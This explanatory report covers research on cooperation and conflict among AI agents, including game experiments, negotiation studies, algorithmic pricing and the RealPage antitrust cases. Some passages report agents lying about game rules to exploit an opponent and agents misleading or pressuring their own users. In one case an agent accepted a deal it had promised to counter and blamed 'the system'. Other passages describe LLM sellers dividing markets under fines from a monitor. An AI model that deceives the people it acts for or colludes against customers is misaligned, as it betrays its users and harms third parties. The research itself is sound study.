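### Training models to cooperate

Training can change what a model tries to achieve as well as what it expects. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune (further train) Gemma 2, a small language model, on a game with the same payoffs as the example dilemma. One reward, based on a moral rule, penalised the model for defecting against a partner that had just cooperated. Another was the sum of both players' payoffs, which makes cooperation the dominant action. Models that had learned to play selfishly could unlearn it, and some of the new behaviour carried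 over to other simple games.

*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) trained GPT-4o on examples of good decisions rather than with rewards. One version learned to act like a purely selfish player, and the other like *homo moralis*, an economic model of a person who gives some weight to what would happen if everyone did the same. In the simplest form of the model, such a person cooperates in the example dilemma if this weight is above one third. The threshold is also one third for an agent relying on similarity, but the moral agent would cooperate even with a partner it expected to defect.

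*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier findings that moral training can make models more cooperative but also easier for selfish models to exploit. It is unclear how far the training generalises. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to settle this.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Other kinds of training may make models less cooperative by accident. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. In its public goods game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a pot, which is doubled and divided equally. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials of each game.

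| Without and with reasoning | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Longer reasoning also made GPT-4o less cooperative. When the researchers had it work through 15 steps before deciding, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The procedure may therefore have changed the model's goal as well as lengthened its reasoning.

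The Claude comparison is the cleanest because it uses the same model with reasoning switched on or off, and cooperation barely fell with reasoning on. The much larger drops for OpenAI's and Google's models could reflect other differences in how the companies trained them.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found a similar pattern in a longer game. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared project. They could also join a group whose members could reward or punish each other at their own expense. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and the other three models without special reasoning training contributed about 14 or 15. o1-mini, which had such training, contributed 5.4 on average, and about 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer, compared with none for the other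 four models.

But more reasoning didn't always mean smaller contributions. The average contribution by o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle setting and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings fell, partly because its agents punished each other more. The researchers ran the highest setting only once, so this trend is uncertain.

The prompts in this experiment described the rules without giving the agents a goal, so the results mostly show what models do by default. A user can easily override this default. In *CoopEval*, where the prompt told models to maximise their own points, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first.

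### Whether cooperative dispositions survive competition

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups with different mixes of the two models. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. But within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, so a user choosing between them would have a reason to pick o1, even if all users would be better off if everyone picked GPT-4o. GPT-4o also became less cooperative as the game went on. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation ended below 50%.

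Further training can have the same effect as users switching models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues trained several language models by having each play against itself and rewarding each player only for its own results. In all three games tested, the models ended up greedy, even those that had cooperated at first.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, then each asks for some number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests. Over many rounds, they do best if whoever values the coins more takes them all, which earns each player an average of 50 per round. If both always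 ask for all ten, they average 27.5 each. The players learned to tell the truth about their hands but still ask for all ten coins.

Piche and colleagues then used a method called Advantage Alignment, which changes how strongly training reinforces each action. An action's *advantage* is how much better it turned out than the agent would normally expect. In simplified form, the method reinforces an action in proportion to:

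> own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × sum of own recent advantages

The number β sets the strength of the second part, which reinforces actions that help the agent's partner when the agent has been doing well and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has been doing badly. The agent learns to reward good treatment and retaliate against bad treatment. With β set to zero, every run ended in greedy play.

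They compared these reciprocal agents with greedy agents and with agents trained on a team reward. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split.

| Agent | Against a greedy agent | Against a team-trained agent | Against a reciprocal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Team-trained** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Reciprocal** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

Team-trained agents do best among themselves, but a greedy agent earns more than a team-trained one whether its partner is greedy or team-trained. If owners could choose only between these two kinds, they would have a reason to switch to greedy agents until no team-trained ones remained. A reciprocal agent, by contrast, earns only 1.3 less than a greedy one against a greedy partner, and 11.6 more against a reciprocal partner. If all partners are greedy or reciprocal, a reciprocal agent therefore earns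 more on average than a greedy one once about one partner in ten is reciprocal.

The researchers also trained new, selfish agents against fixed opponents to look for weaknesses. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model set to reason only briefly, the new agent learned to lie about the rules. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B then asked for fewer coins. Against a reciprocal agent, the new agent found no such weakness and learned to cooperate.

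These results cover only two-player games. The method failed in two of the eight training runs, which produced greedy agents. All three runs on another model, Olmo 3, broke down, and the model's answers became malformed. The developer also has to know both players' rewards during training, though not after deployment.

The researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself, so reciprocal agents from different training runs never met. Agents that rival firms trained separately might disagree about which requests are greedy. If one retaliated against a request that its partner considered fair, the partner might retaliate in turn, and two agents that were both willing to cooperate could end up punishing each other.

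## Principals who choose what their agents want

A principal can sometimes do better by giving its agent an objective that differs from its own. Economists call this strategic delegation. For example, a developer that doesn't value retaliation may still train its agent to retaliate against greedy partners because of how other agents will respond to that disposition.

### Managers who sell too much

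Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, study two firms whose owners care only about profit but leave decisions to managers. (Vickers and Sklivas published similar models at about the same time.) The owners first decide how to reward their managers. The managers then learn each other's incentives and choose how much to produce. Each manager tries to maximise:

> α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue

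If α is 1, the manager maximises profit. If α is lower, the manager ignores part of the cost of production, which has the same effect as a bonus for each unit sold.

Suppose the firms sell the same product, and the margin on each unit (its price minus the cost of making it) is 30 minus the firms' total output. A manager's best output is then half of (30 + bonus − the other firm's output). Without bonuses, both managers produce 10, the margin is 10, and each owner gets 100.

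| | Outputs | Margin per unit | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No bonuses** | 10, 10 | 10 | 100, 100 |
| **First owner adds a bonus of 7.5** | 15, 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5, 56.25 |
| **Both owners add a bonus of 6** | 12, 12 | 6 | 72, 72 |

A bonus of 7.5 makes the first manager produce more than would maximise profit at the other firm's current output. But the other manager knows this and cuts its own output, which leaves the first owner better off. The first owner therefore gains from having a manager who doesn't share its goal. (These profits leave out the managers' pay, because an owner can lower the basic salary to make up for the bonus.)

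The second owner can do the same. If each owner can choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 6, they face a social dilemma of their own:

| | Second owner adds no bonus | Second owner adds a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner adds no bonus** | 100, 100 | 64, 112 |
| **First owner adds a bonus** | 112, 64 | 72, 72 |

Adding the bonus is each owner's dominant action, although both would prefer that neither added it. Even if they can choose any bonus, they end up with 72 each, because a bonus of 6 is the best response to a bonus of 6. Their customers benefit, since total output rises from 20 to 24 and the price falls by 4.

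This happens only when a few firms compete. A monopolist has no rival to influence, so its owner wants the manager to maximise profit. Fershtman and Judd show that owners also return to rewarding profit alone as the number of firms grows very large.

### The reverse case, when firms compete on price

The result changes if the firms sell different products and compete on price. Suppose each firm sells 40 units, minus 3 times its own margin, plus 2 times the other firm's margin. If both managers maximise profit, each charges a margin of 10, sells 30 units and earns 300.

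When one firm raises its margin by 3, the other firm's manager does best by raising that firm's margin by 1. Each owner therefore wants its manager to charge more than would otherwise be best, and can bring this about by penalising sales. In equilibrium, each owner sets a penalty of about 2.67 per unit. Each firm's margin rises to 12, its sales fall to 28, and its owner earns 336.

Both owners now gain from distorting their managers' objectives, and their customers pay more. An aggressive manager leads a rival to produce less when firms choose quantities, but to cut its price when they compete on price. A principal therefore needs to know how other agents will respond before it can tell whether to make its own agent more or less aggressive.

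### Why rivals have to know the instructions

A secret bonus would reduce the profit of the owner who offered it, because a bonus raises profit only if the rival knows about it and cuts output. In the quantity example, the other manager would keep producing 10. The manager with a bonus of 7.5 would produce 13.75, and that manager's owner would earn about 86 instead of 100.

The rival also has to believe the bonus will last. Once the rival has cut its output to 7.5, the first owner would like to secretly cancel its manager's bonus. The manager would then produce 11.25, and the owner would earn about 127 instead of 112.5. A rival that expects this has less reason to cut its output.

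Fershtman and Judd assume that owners rarely change managers' contracts, so managers can learn each other's incentives over time. But a user can rewrite an AI agent's prompt in seconds, so others would have little reason to rely on a published prompt unless they could check that the agent was still following it.

An owner could instead order its manager to produce exactly 10. The other owner can't influence a manager whose output is fixed, so if both owners give this order, neither gains by changing it. But then the managers can't respond to changes in demand, which is a large part of why the owners hired them. People who delegate to AI agents face the same trade-off.

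Agents that learn from experience can adapt to each other's behaviour, so they may not need to read each other's instructions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) study users whose learning agents repeatedly compete on their behalf, as in online auctions. They find that users generally have an incentive to misreport their parameters to their own agents, which can lead to very different outcomes from those standard analysis predicts.

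### Safe Pareto improvements

Principals can also change their agents' objectives to make conflict less harmful for everyone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country's parliament appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

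| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country is always better off raising an army, so by default both do. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and get −3 each. The parliaments can't tell whether there will be a war, because each representative wants to demand the desert only if the other doesn't.

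The parliaments can make war impossible without deciding who should get the desert. They tell their representatives not to raise armies, and to act as if both demanding the desert unarmed were worth −3 to each country. The representatives now face a choice with the same structure and payoffs as the armed one, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as its armed counterpart.

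This is a safe Pareto improvement, meaning that every principal does at least as well as it would have done by default, however the agents would have played. For example, if each representative would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, independently of the other, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to estimate this probability to know that neither country will do worse.

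The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The representatives never choose an action that is always worse than another, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play.
- They play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.
- The instructions are binding and visible, and each country's instruction applies only if the other country gives a matching one.

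Without the last condition, a country could raise an army against an unarmed neighbour and get 5.

Computer programs could meet this condition by reading each other's code. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both principals submit it, neither can gain by switching to another program. But even a trivial difference between two programs would make them defect. A more robust program cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. Two of these programs always cooperate with each other, and the 1% chance of cooperating without a simulation stops them from simulating each other forever.

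Sometimes only one principal needs to change its agent's objective. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource that one of them manages. The other robot has an incentive to steal it, so the manager wastes effort controlling access. The second robot's owner can forbid theft and adjust the robot's payoffs so that the rest of the game keeps its structure. The manager then allows unrestricted access, and both owners benefit.

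### Payments and the problem of choosing an improvement

In many games, principals have no wasteful action that they can replace as easily as raising an army. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) therefore lets the agents play a game with tokens that have no value in themselves. For each combination of tokens, the principals commit in advance to the actions they will take and the payments they will make.

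One example is a version of Chicken, with these payoffs:

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 6, 1 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

The players' total payoff is highest, at 7, when only the first player dares. Suppose the token game ends with the first player swerving and the second daring. They can instead do the reverse, with the first player paying the second 4. The first player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the second still gets 5. Similar commitments for the other outcomes give the first player 3.6 when both choose to swerve and −6 when both choose to dare. The second player's payoffs never change, and the first player's payoffs keep the same relative spacing, so both have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before.

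The researchers tested 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 to 9 actions per player. Payments made safe improvements considerably more common and increased the gains. But a game often has several safe improvements, and principals may prefer different ones. Payments tend to make this disagreement worse, because they can shift gains from one principal to another.

The principals can also sell the benefit of avoiding conflict to an outsider. In a symmetrical version of Chicken, the players' payoffs add up to −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. The players agree never to crash in reality. If both dare in the token game, each still gets −9, and the outsider gets the 24 they saved. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six should pay up to two thirds of a point for this right, and the players can share the payment. The outsider must not influence the agents' choices,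 unlike someone who pays agents to cooperate.

### Whether each principal would agree

An improvement that is safe compared with what the agents would have done can still tempt them to do something else. For example, if war does no damage, a country may appoint a more aggressive representative. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, calls this a central open problem. A principal may refuse to take part unless it knows that the other side won't demand more as a result.

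The group is particularly interested in surrogate goals, where an AI agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor values slightly more than the original one, so that others threaten the new goal instead. For example, a firm's agent might care about a worthless digital token slightly more than about the firm's data. An extortionist would then do best to threaten the token. The agent would concede as much as before, but if negotiations failed, the firm would lose only the token.

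The timing of a surrogate goal matters because an agent that has already made its demands may have set them knowing that a failed negotiation would do little harm, which would give other agents less reason to accept the goal. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval is sensible protection against misalignment, but it could prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available.

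DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that first negotiate as usual and then replace a wasteful outcome with a better one. They give conditions under which each principal would want to use such a program. The conditions include assumptions about how others treat participating agents, and each program must be able to check what the other would have done in different circumstances. This may be hard to check for a neural network, even if its code is public.

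### Separate agents or one joint system

Principals can avoid bargaining between their agents by building a single system to act for all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this with building separate but compatible systems.

Like the reciprocal agents described earlier, separately trained systems may disagree about what is fair, even if each does what its developer wants. One may consider an equal split fair, while the other prefers whatever gives the highest total. If both have committed to reject unfair offers, they may end up in a conflict that neither wants. People raised in different societies also have different standards. When Western students proposed how to split a sum of money with someone who could reject the offer, their average offers were usually 42–48%. In 15 small-scale societies, average offers ranged from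 25% to 57%. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help AI systems agree, because there may be no uniquely rational standard of fairness to discover.

Developers could make separate systems compatible by agreeing on how to reward and train them. If they built one joint system instead, they would have to agree on how it should weigh their goals, or what share of the project each would own. Either way, the developers do some of the bargaining they would otherwise have left to their systems. This may be easier if they negotiate early, before they know which arrangement would favour whom.

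A joint system also prevents conflicts that arise from small errors in separate agents' objectives. Conitzer and Oesterheld give a version of the Traveler's Dilemma in which two agents each provide part of a service, with a quality from 0 to 7. The whole service is only as good as its worse part. Each agent values the quality of the whole service, but gets an extra 4 if its part is worse than the other's, or 2 if they are equal. Each therefore keeps undercutting the other until both reach 0, which could not happen if one agent controlled both parts.

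The Center on Long-Term Risk article concludes that a joint system seems better for the world, but developers may have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones. But a joint system isn't always better for outsiders. If one agent chose both firms' output in the quantity example above, it would produce 15 units instead of 20. The owners' combined profit would rise from 200 to 225, and customers would pay 5 more per unit.

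Principals can also keep their interests separate and share only an intermediary. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral language model talks confidentially to two parties, infers what each wants and proposes a deal to replace their original one. The original stands unless both accept the new deal. The parties still have to trust whoever runs the model, and critics doubt that a profit-making platform can be loyal to both its users and its shareholders.

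### How the choice of model affects a deal

Recent experiments with separate agents show how much a principal's choices can affect the total gains from a deal and who gets them. In Liang and Xu (2026), *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, one language model negotiated with another over the quantity of goods it would buy and the payment. The buyer knew more than the seller about demand for the goods. The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

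More capable models created larger joint gains. If we ignore the cost of delay, the weakest group achieved 91.0% of the highest possible joint profit and the strongest achieved 98.9%. The weakest models also accepted deals that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. But the models took on average about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical equilibrium. When the researchers made delay costly, delay eliminated 21–34% of the possible gains.

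The company that made the model better predicted who received the gains. When both sides used the same company's models, the buyer got 40% of the joint profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model got only 27% when selling to other companies' strongest models. A user who chose it for its general capability could therefore have received a small share of a large profit.

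When models come from the same company, the stronger one usually has the advantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude agents trade the real belongings of 69 employees. The employees carried out the trades from one market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which Claude Opus 4.5 traded for some employees and the weaker Haiku 4.5 traded for others. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12.

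Employees with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Some of these deals may have come at the expense of people with Haiku in the same market, so the difference doesn't prove that Opus increased the total gains. Employees gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, so people with a weaker agent may not realise that they need a better one.

### How instructions affect a deal

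In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on its prices or its chance of selling. Sellers who gave this instruction did get about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews.

Liang and Xu found much larger effects when they changed an agent's patience, meaning how much it values a deal in the next round compared with the same deal now. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in profit shares that they could attribute to their experimental design. They also tested whether principals would gain by making agents more or less patient than themselves.

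When a deal one round later was worth 90% as much to the principal, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their prompt gave that true figure. As buyers, five of the nine did better if the prompt made them less patient. When the true figure was 70%, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt gave it as 90%. The best objective to give an agent therefore depends on its role and model as well as the principal's real interests.

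Each agent knew the other's stated patience, so the setup had the visibility that strategic delegation requires. But the researchers held the other side's instructions fixed, so they did not test what happens when both principals choose their prompts strategically. As with the owners' bonuses, each principal might gain by doing this alone but lose if both did it.

Differences between users can also carry over into the deals their agents make. *Project Deal* gave everyone the same kind of interview, but Imas and colleagues let people write their own prompts for negotiating agents. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), the results varied more than when people negotiated directly with each other.

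### Users who stay involved

A user can also guide an agent during the negotiation. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that received all their user's preferences in a prompt with agents that could consult the user. Another language model played the user. The study ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models, and in the main comparison only one side had an active user.

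Having an active user raised a side's payoff by 13.7% on average. The largest gains were 36% in haggling over a price and 26% in splitting $100, games where one side's gain is mostly the other's loss. Gains were not significant in two games where the agents divided several kinds of item and could both benefit by trading away what they valued less. User involvement therefore seems to have affected how the agents split the total payoff more than the size of that total. If both sides had active users, much of the advantage might disappear.

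The gain depended on what the user contributed. Users who spoke normally at the start and then left everything to the agent gained 7.0%, and users who never gave guidance gained nothing. But even these passive users changed how the agents behaved. Agents misled or unjustifiably pressured their own users in 8.6% of negotiations when the user was passive and in 14.3% when the user was active. One agent told its user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

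Agents also presented flexible preferences as fixed demands in about 17% of negotiations with an active user, compared with 3% without one. One user described a figure as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Such bluffs were only weakly related to the payoff, so they did not reliably get users a better deal, though a user might welcome one that did.

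## Pricing agents whose shared interest harms customers

Firms that hold a stake in each other's profits have less reason to undercut each other, so their customers pay more. The increase depends on the size of the stake.

### What a stake in a rival does to prices

Take the two firms from the quantity example again, where the margin on each unit is 30 minus total output. Suppose each firm's agent now cares about the rival as well, and maximises:

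> own profit + *w* × the rival's profit

If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, one more unit from the first firm earns it the margin, 30 − q₁ − q₂. But the extra unit also lowers the price of everything both firms sell by 1. That loses the first firm q₁ and the rival q₂, and the agent counts the rival's loss at weight *w*. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss:

> 30 − q₁ − q₂ = q₁ + *w* × q₂

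The firms are identical, so both produce the same amount, which comes to 30/(3 + *w*).

| Weight on rival's profit | Output of each firm | Margin per unit | Profit of each firm | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
| 1/3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 162 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 | 112.5 | 112.5 |

Customers' benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. As the weight rises from 0 to 1, the firms together gain 25 and their customers lose 87.5. Even a small stake matters, since a weight of one third gives the firms nearly two thirds of the extra profit. (Paying managers for sales had the opposite effect in this market, and cut the margin to 6.)

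If two firms each kept three quarters of their profit and gave the rest to the other, each would give the other's profit a weight of one third relative to its own. In the example dilemma, any more sharing than that makes cooperation the dominant action. The same arrangement stops two research agents from both defecting, but here it makes customers pay more, because they aren't players in the game.

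Economists use such weights to study common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in competing firms. For example, an investor with 30% of one airline and 10% of its rival would want the first airline to give the rival's profit one third as much weight as its own. Economists disagree about how far managers act on what these investors want.

### High prices without a shared interest

Firms can also keep prices high when each cares only about its own profit. Suppose each firm produces 7.5 as long as the other does, and both go back to 10 for good if either produces more. A firm that breaks this pattern earns the most in that round by producing 11.25. It earns about 126.6 instead of 112.5, a gain of about 14, but then loses 12.5 in every later round. Breaking the pattern is therefore profitable only if the firm expects fewer than about 1.1 further rounds on average.

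Software can strengthen this threat by shortening the rounds. A firm that undercuts a rival may gain extra sales for a week if the rival checks prices weekly, but only for a few minutes if a program checks constantly.

The two cases differ in what a firm would do if its rival couldn't see its actions. A firm that valued both firms' profits equally would still hold back, while one that held back only for fear of retaliation would expand at once.

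A common pricing supplier can lead to high prices whether or not its software gives clients a shared interest. If the software maximises the clients' total profit, each client behaves as if it valued the others' profits as much as its own, a weight of 1. If it maximises each client's profit separately, the weight is 0, even though they all run the same program. The supplier may still pass information between clients that helps them coordinate or catch anyone who undercuts. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub.

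### Petrol stations in Germany

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. Germany makes stations disclose their prices, so a program can follow every competitor. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

Nobody had recorded which stations adopted the software, so the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four pricing behaviors: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

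Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as being in places where margins were about to rise anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from how many of its brand's stations had adopted. A brand's headquarters may subsidise new technology for all its stations, regardless of local conditions.

In a summary with the same title, two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report that margins rose by about 15% on average. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors. In places with two or three stations, they rose only if all the stations adopted the software, and then by almost 40% compared with places where none did. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should have raised margins at isolated stations too.

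It is less clear how this happened. Where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. That looks like retaliation between firms with separate interests. But the researchers couldn't see which software each station used, so some competitors may have shared a supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used the product of one company, a2i Systems. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand, and suggest that authorities survey which software every station uses to distinguish between the two explanations.

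### Language models as sellers

In an experiment, researchers set each agent's objective, so they can rule out common owners and pooled profits. Clark and Ershov cite several studies in which simple learning programs kept prices high by temporarily punishing price cuts. Other algorithms, or other combinations of them, made markets more competitive.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues had the language models GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 run two firms that sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. Each product's price was 100 minus half the firms' combined output of it. In the most striking version, one firm could make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were the reverse. The agents played 50 rounds without knowing how many there would be. They could keep notes but couldn't talk to each other. In all ten runs reported for this version, each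 firm soon took over the product it could make more cheaply.

This resembles market division, a form of collusion in which competitors stay out of each other's markets. But the agents often produced so much that customers paid less than they would have if the firms had competed normally. A common outcome was about 80 units from one firm and 5 from the other, which gives a price of 57.5. In ordinary competition, where each firm maximises its own profit in every round, they would have made about 47 and 27 units, and the price would have been about 63. A low-cost firm exploiting a monopoly would have made 60 units and charged 70.

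### Fines compared with instructions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop agents from dividing the same kind of market between them. Each pairing matched two copies of one model or two different models, drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times under each of three conditions.

In one condition, the agents had no rules. In another, their prompts banned collusion and market division, with no penalty. In the last, a program checked the firms' public output figures after each round for warning signs, such as each firm specialising in one product. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. Firms could reduce their fines by behaving well for two rounds. The rules were public, and every agent received a notice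 of its current standing.

The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 on how much the firms specialised and how much a single firm dominated each product, compared with ordinary competition.

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with the highest score** | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| **Firms' average total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

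The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini scored higher with it (3.60) than without it (2.93). The agents' prompts still gave them a reason to pursue profit, and breaking the ban had no consequences. The enforced rules lowered the average score in all six pairings. Pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model, so a common origin doesn't seem to have mattered.

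The enforced rules leave the agents' goals alone and change what they earn. By the researchers' reasoning, a selfish agent will comply if:

> chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ gain from colluding

In the quantity example, each firm gains 12.5 a round when both hold output down to 7.5. If a regulator caught them one time in four, the penalty would have to be at least 50 to deter them. In the experiment, the threat of penalties alone was rarely enough. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

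These results show that penalties changed the agents' behaviour far more than instructions did, but not that customers benefited. The score measures the behaviour that the program fined, so a lower score means that the agents did less of it. The score also ignores prices, so the split of 80 units and 5 described above would get the highest score even though it makes both products cheaper than ordinary competition would.

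The profit figures raise the same doubt. Under ordinary competition, the two firms together would earn about 2,889 a round, so the 79,829 they earned without rules equals about 28 rounds of competitive profit. The runs probably lasted longer than that, since the agents could look back over 30 rounds and the original experiment lasted 50, so the firms probably earned less than they would have by competing normally. Profits were lower still under the enforced rules, at least partly because of the fines. A regulator that wanted to protect customers would do better to base its penalties on prices or margins. The researchers warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only markets with two firms.

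### The RealPage cases

In the United States, federal and state governments have acted mainly against companies that supply pricing software to competing sellers. The most important target is RealPage, the largest US provider of software that recommends rents to apartment landlords. The Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants.

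The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential data, including signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy, which its software used to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that software features called guardrails overrode the ordinary calculation in ways that tended to raise rents, and that RealPage held meetings where competing landlords discussed prices.

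The landlords kept their profits separate, but they allegedly shared software that moved their rents together. A landlord that raises its rent may lose tenants to the building next door, but it loses fewer if the same software raises the rent there too.

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026, as WSOC-TV reported. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains the detailed rules:

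| What the software does | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|
| Recommends a rent | It may use public data and the landlord's own data, but with narrow exceptions not other landlords' confidential data |
| Learns from past leases | Other landlords' confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from a lease still in force |
| Adjusts for location | Models trained on such data may not distinguish areas smaller than a state |
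| Limits daily changes in its recommendations | The limit must be the same for cuts and increases, and each landlord sets its own |
| Accepts recommendations automatically | Each landlord must choose the conditions for this |
| Lets landlords override a recommendation | RealPage may not discourage them, or reward them for accepting |

The data rules still let a model learn from old, statewide data how renters generally respond to a higher rent, but they prohibit it from using confidential data to work out what the building across the street is charging this month. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for confidential data and hosting discussions of pricing strategy, and a monitor will check its compliance for three years.

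Critics consider the settlement too weak. Common Dreams quoted Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who called it a sham and argued that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". The German evidence partly supports this objection, because those stations' margins rose even though their prices were public. Advertised rents remain public under the settlement, so landlords' programs can still track one another's rents and respond to cuts.

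Renters sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

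In July 2026, a Tennessee federal judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia could still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They can't seek damages for their residents, because the renters' settlements already cover those claims, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports. On October 2, a judge refused to dismiss the case that Oregon and other states had brought alongside the Justice Department, according to an Oregon Department of Justice announcement, *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026). A judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date for the District of Columbia's own case.

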